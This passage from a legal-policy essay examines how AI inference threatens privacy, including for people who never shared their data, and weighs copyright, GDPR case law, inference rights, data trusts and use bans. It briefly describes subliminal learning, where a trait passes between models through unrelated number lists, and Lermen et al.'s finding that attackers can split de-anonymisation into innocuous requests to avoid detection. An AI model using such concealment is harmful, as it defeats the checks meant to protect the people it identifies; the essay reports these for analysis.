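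Models can also predict what a particular person would say about subjects she has never discussed. The experiment with 1,000 simulated people that Jurcys and his co-authors cite has since been redone with a newer model. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised November 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each person and asked it to predict the answers.

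| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Interview with 80% removed at random | 67.1% |
| Bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% |
| Full interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using a smaller model trained on other participants | 75.2% |
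| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic details alone are barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer, so a company can't simulate a stranger well from her age and address. It needs some information specific to her, but not much. Cutting four-fifths of the interview lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, which suggests that someone who removed most of her posts from the web might still be fairly predictable. Replacing the interviewee's words with a summary lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the wording, which is mainly what copyright protects, hardly mattered.

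The gain from training on other participants matters most for people who gave nothing. Before that training, the smaller model got 69% of answers right with the same interviews and surveys. Training on what other people had said added six points, so nobody could have prevented the improvement by withholding her own answers from the training.

The simulations predicted people's behavior in games played for real money no better than the average response did, so they captured stated attitudes better than conduct. The participants had agreed to take part, received $60, and limited the use of their data to academic research. A company that simulated the narrator from the facts on her blog would need no such agreement under copyright law or, in most cases, digital replica laws.

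### Learning from other models' output

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, so a developer could benefit from the narrator's blog without holding a copy of any post, and could search its dataset for her name and find nothing.

Such a search may miss some of what a model will learn from the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on these lists, which never mentioned animals, a second model chose owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. This worked only when both models came from the same or a very similar starting model, and a preference for owls is much simpler than a medical history. But the result weakens the assurance a developer can give by checking synthetic data for names.

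### Agents that read other people's messages

Personal agents give companies a more direct way to learn about people who never dealt with them. If the narrator connects an agent to her email to arrange her appointments, the agent can also read every email her friend has sent her.

In September, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) said it expected more cases about agents, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. On 4 December it intervened over plans by several global technology companies to train models on data their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) reports that the companies committed not to do this after discussions with the commission. The commission called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said that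 the practice did not comply with the GDPR. Several companies also made commitments about sensitive data such as health records, though talks on that and other issues continue.

Copyright would have given the friend very little protection. She owns any copyright in her emails even though they are in the narrator's inbox, but a message such as "the scan is on Tuesday" is probably too short to qualify. She could hardly attach a machine-readable reservation of rights to every message. A new right to own data might have made things worse, because the narrator could plausibly have claimed to own the inbox and licensed it to the company in return for a cheaper subscription.

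The GDPR protects the friend whether or not she has an account. It generally doesn't apply to the narrator's purely personal use of email, but it does apply to the company that trains on the messages. The friend is unlikely to know about the agent, so she would not have complained. The regulator protected her by acting without waiting for a complaint.

The Data Protection Commission did not name the companies or publish their commitments, and no court has tested its view of the law. Its statement deals with training, so agents may still read messages to carry out their tasks and draw conclusions from them. The commission reminded people that they can opt out of training, but this does little to help someone who doesn't know which company's agent has read her emails.

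### Who could own a conclusion

Suppose a model reads the narrator's email and concludes that her friend is ill because the narrator has offered her lifts to a hospital. The friend wrote none of those messages, so owning her own records would not help her. The company that runs the model might claim to own the conclusion, since its software produced it.

A broader theory of ownership could also cover conclusions. Jurcys and colleagues start from the principle that personal data belong to the person they come from or concern. But the narrator's offers of lifts come from one woman and concern both, so both would own them under this principle, and the problem of jointly created data would return.

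Even joint ownership would not cover the general pattern behind the conclusion. The model can draw a conclusion from repeated lifts to a hospital because it has learned from data about millions of other people. No patient could claim that pattern as her own, and deleting one patient's data would not change it.

### Inferred information in EU law

Data protection fits this problem better because it gives rights to the person the information is about, whoever supplied it. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, so even someone else's opinion of a person can be that person's data.

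The court has also applied the stricter rules on sensitive data to facts that people can only infer. *OT* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that put certain declarations of interests online, including the name of the declarant's partner. The judges reasoned that the name could indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation. The inference doesn't have to be certain. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else.

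Under this approach, the sensitive data rules cover more information as models improve and can infer more from it, whereas rights against copying cover less. This expansion could eventually make the rules unworkable. If a model can infer an illness from someone's shopping, sleep and spelling, almost any record about that person might count as health data and need one of the GDPR's specific exceptions. Courts would probably have to limit the approach, perhaps to cases where someone draws the inference or is likely to.

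Legislators might also narrow the law. Lawgent's summary of Korff's paper reports that attempts to revive the narrower definition of personal data continue.

People have less control over how a company reaches its conclusions. In *YS and Others* (2014), migrants wanted to see the legal analysis that Dutch officials had written about their applications for residence permits. The court held that they could see the facts about themselves in it, but that the analysis itself was not personal data. In *Nowak*, the court was more willing to treat opinions as personal data, but it stressed that a candidate could not use the right to correct inaccurate data to change wrong exam answers.

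A person who wants to challenge an inference must first find out that it exists. Even if she asks the right company what it holds about her, the company may have no stored record to disclose, because the model may generate the inference anew each time someone asks a question.

### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that EU law treats inferences as "economy class" personal data, with weaker protection than data people supply themselves. Their right would cover high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage a reputation, or which support important decisions although nobody can easily verify them. Before using one, a company would have to explain:

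1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. An insurer that used the narrator's emails to predict her friend's medical costs would probably fail at the first step, even if the prediction was accurate. This is the proposal's main advantage over a right to correct errors, because a true inference about an illness can do more harm than a false one.

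The proposal fits insurers, employers and banks, which know what decisions they are making and can document them. The developer of a general assistant can't justify every conclusion in advance because it doesn't know what its users will ask, and a stalker who asks a model to identify an anonymous writer won't justify the inference either. EU legislators have not adopted the right as Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed it. Even if they did, it would still depend partly on the affected person learning about the inference and objecting.

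### Data as a relation between people

The law professor Salomé Viljoen thinks rights like these share a deeper problem. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), she distinguishes two kinds of relation that data collection creates. A "vertical" relation connects a person to the company that collects her data. "Horizontal" relations connect her to everyone who resembles her in some relevant way, because a company can use what it learns from her to make decisions about them.

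In her example, a man shares a picture of his tattoo, and the picture helps to train software that later leads the authorities to treat another man with a similar tattoo as a gang member. Even if the first man agreed to everything and was paid fairly, the arrangement harms the second man, who had no part in it.

Viljoen's criticism applies to both traditional grounds. She calls reforms based on ownership "propertarian" and those based on personal dignity and autonomy "dignitarian", and argues that both focus mainly on the vertical relation. Owners bargain over their own data, and people with data protection rights mostly consent or object on their own behalf. Neither process gives much weight to the interests of people the resulting model will classify. Kamp also prefers public governance to ownership, partly because AI systems generate inferences that go far beyond their inputs.

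Park's results give some support to her view, since the model predicted each participant better after learning from the others. But they also show why the vertical relation still matters. Without an interview or survey, training on other participants raised accuracy only to 62.2%. Most of the gain in accuracy still came from the participants' own accounts, so an individual right to withhold those accounts would have protected participants from much of the prediction.

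Viljoen's argument doesn't always favour less data collection. If data are useful because they relate people to each other, a hospital may have good reason to learn from one patient to treat another, even if the first would rather not take part. She wants public institutions to decide which purposes justify collection. A majority might approve something that badly harms a minority, so people would still need some individual rights against the institution.

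### Data trusts and bans on particular uses

A data trust is one way to represent people collectively. In *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed that people pool their rights over their data and appoint trustees to exercise them. The trustees would owe members a legal duty of undivided loyalty. Trusts could set different terms, so one might encourage medical research while another refused almost every use. People could move between them.

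A trust could deal with some problems that individuals can't handle alone. It could hire experts to question a company about its inferences, and it would notice if thousands of members had the same complaint. It could also refuse a use of their data because of its effect on outsiders, if members had told it to consider outsiders.

But the trust's duty would be to its members, and the friend might not be one. Its threat to withdraw their data would also be weak if a model could learn the same patterns from everyone else. Park and colleagues needed only about a thousand people to improve their predictions. A trust that represented half of all patients with an illness could not stop a developer from learning about the illness from the other half.

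A ban on a particular use of data applies wherever the data came from. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 generally forbids health insurers and employers to use genetic information against people, and it counts a relative's illness as genetic information. It therefore protects a woman whose sister has published the family's medical history, without requiring her to own the history or persuade her sister to delete it. The Act does not cover life insurance, so a life insurer could still use the same facts unless state law forbade it.

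The EU's AI Act contains several bans of this kind, in force since February 2025. It forbids companies to build face recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately, and largely forbids employers and schools to use AI to infer people's emotions. It also bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to deduce someone's sexual orientation, religion or political opinions. More capable models can now infer the same things from a person's writing, which the last ban does not cover because ordinary text is not biometric data.

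A broader ban on identifying anonymous authors would protect someone who writes about an abusive partner, but it could also stop a historian from finding out who wrote an unsigned pamphlet or a newspaper from exposing a paid propagandist. Since 2018, it has been a crime in the United Kingdom to re-identify data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it, with defences for purposes such as preventing crime. The offence depends on the organisation's consent rather than that of the person in the data, and it would not normally cover identifying someone who simply posts under a nickname.

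Bans are also hard to enforce against individuals. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can detect most attempts at identification, because an attacker can split the work into harmless-looking requests to summarise, search and rank. Companies can't run such checks on downloaded models at all. An insurer that used the friend's illness to set her premium would leave records for a regulator to inspect, but a former colleague with a few of her messages and a model on his own computer probably would not.
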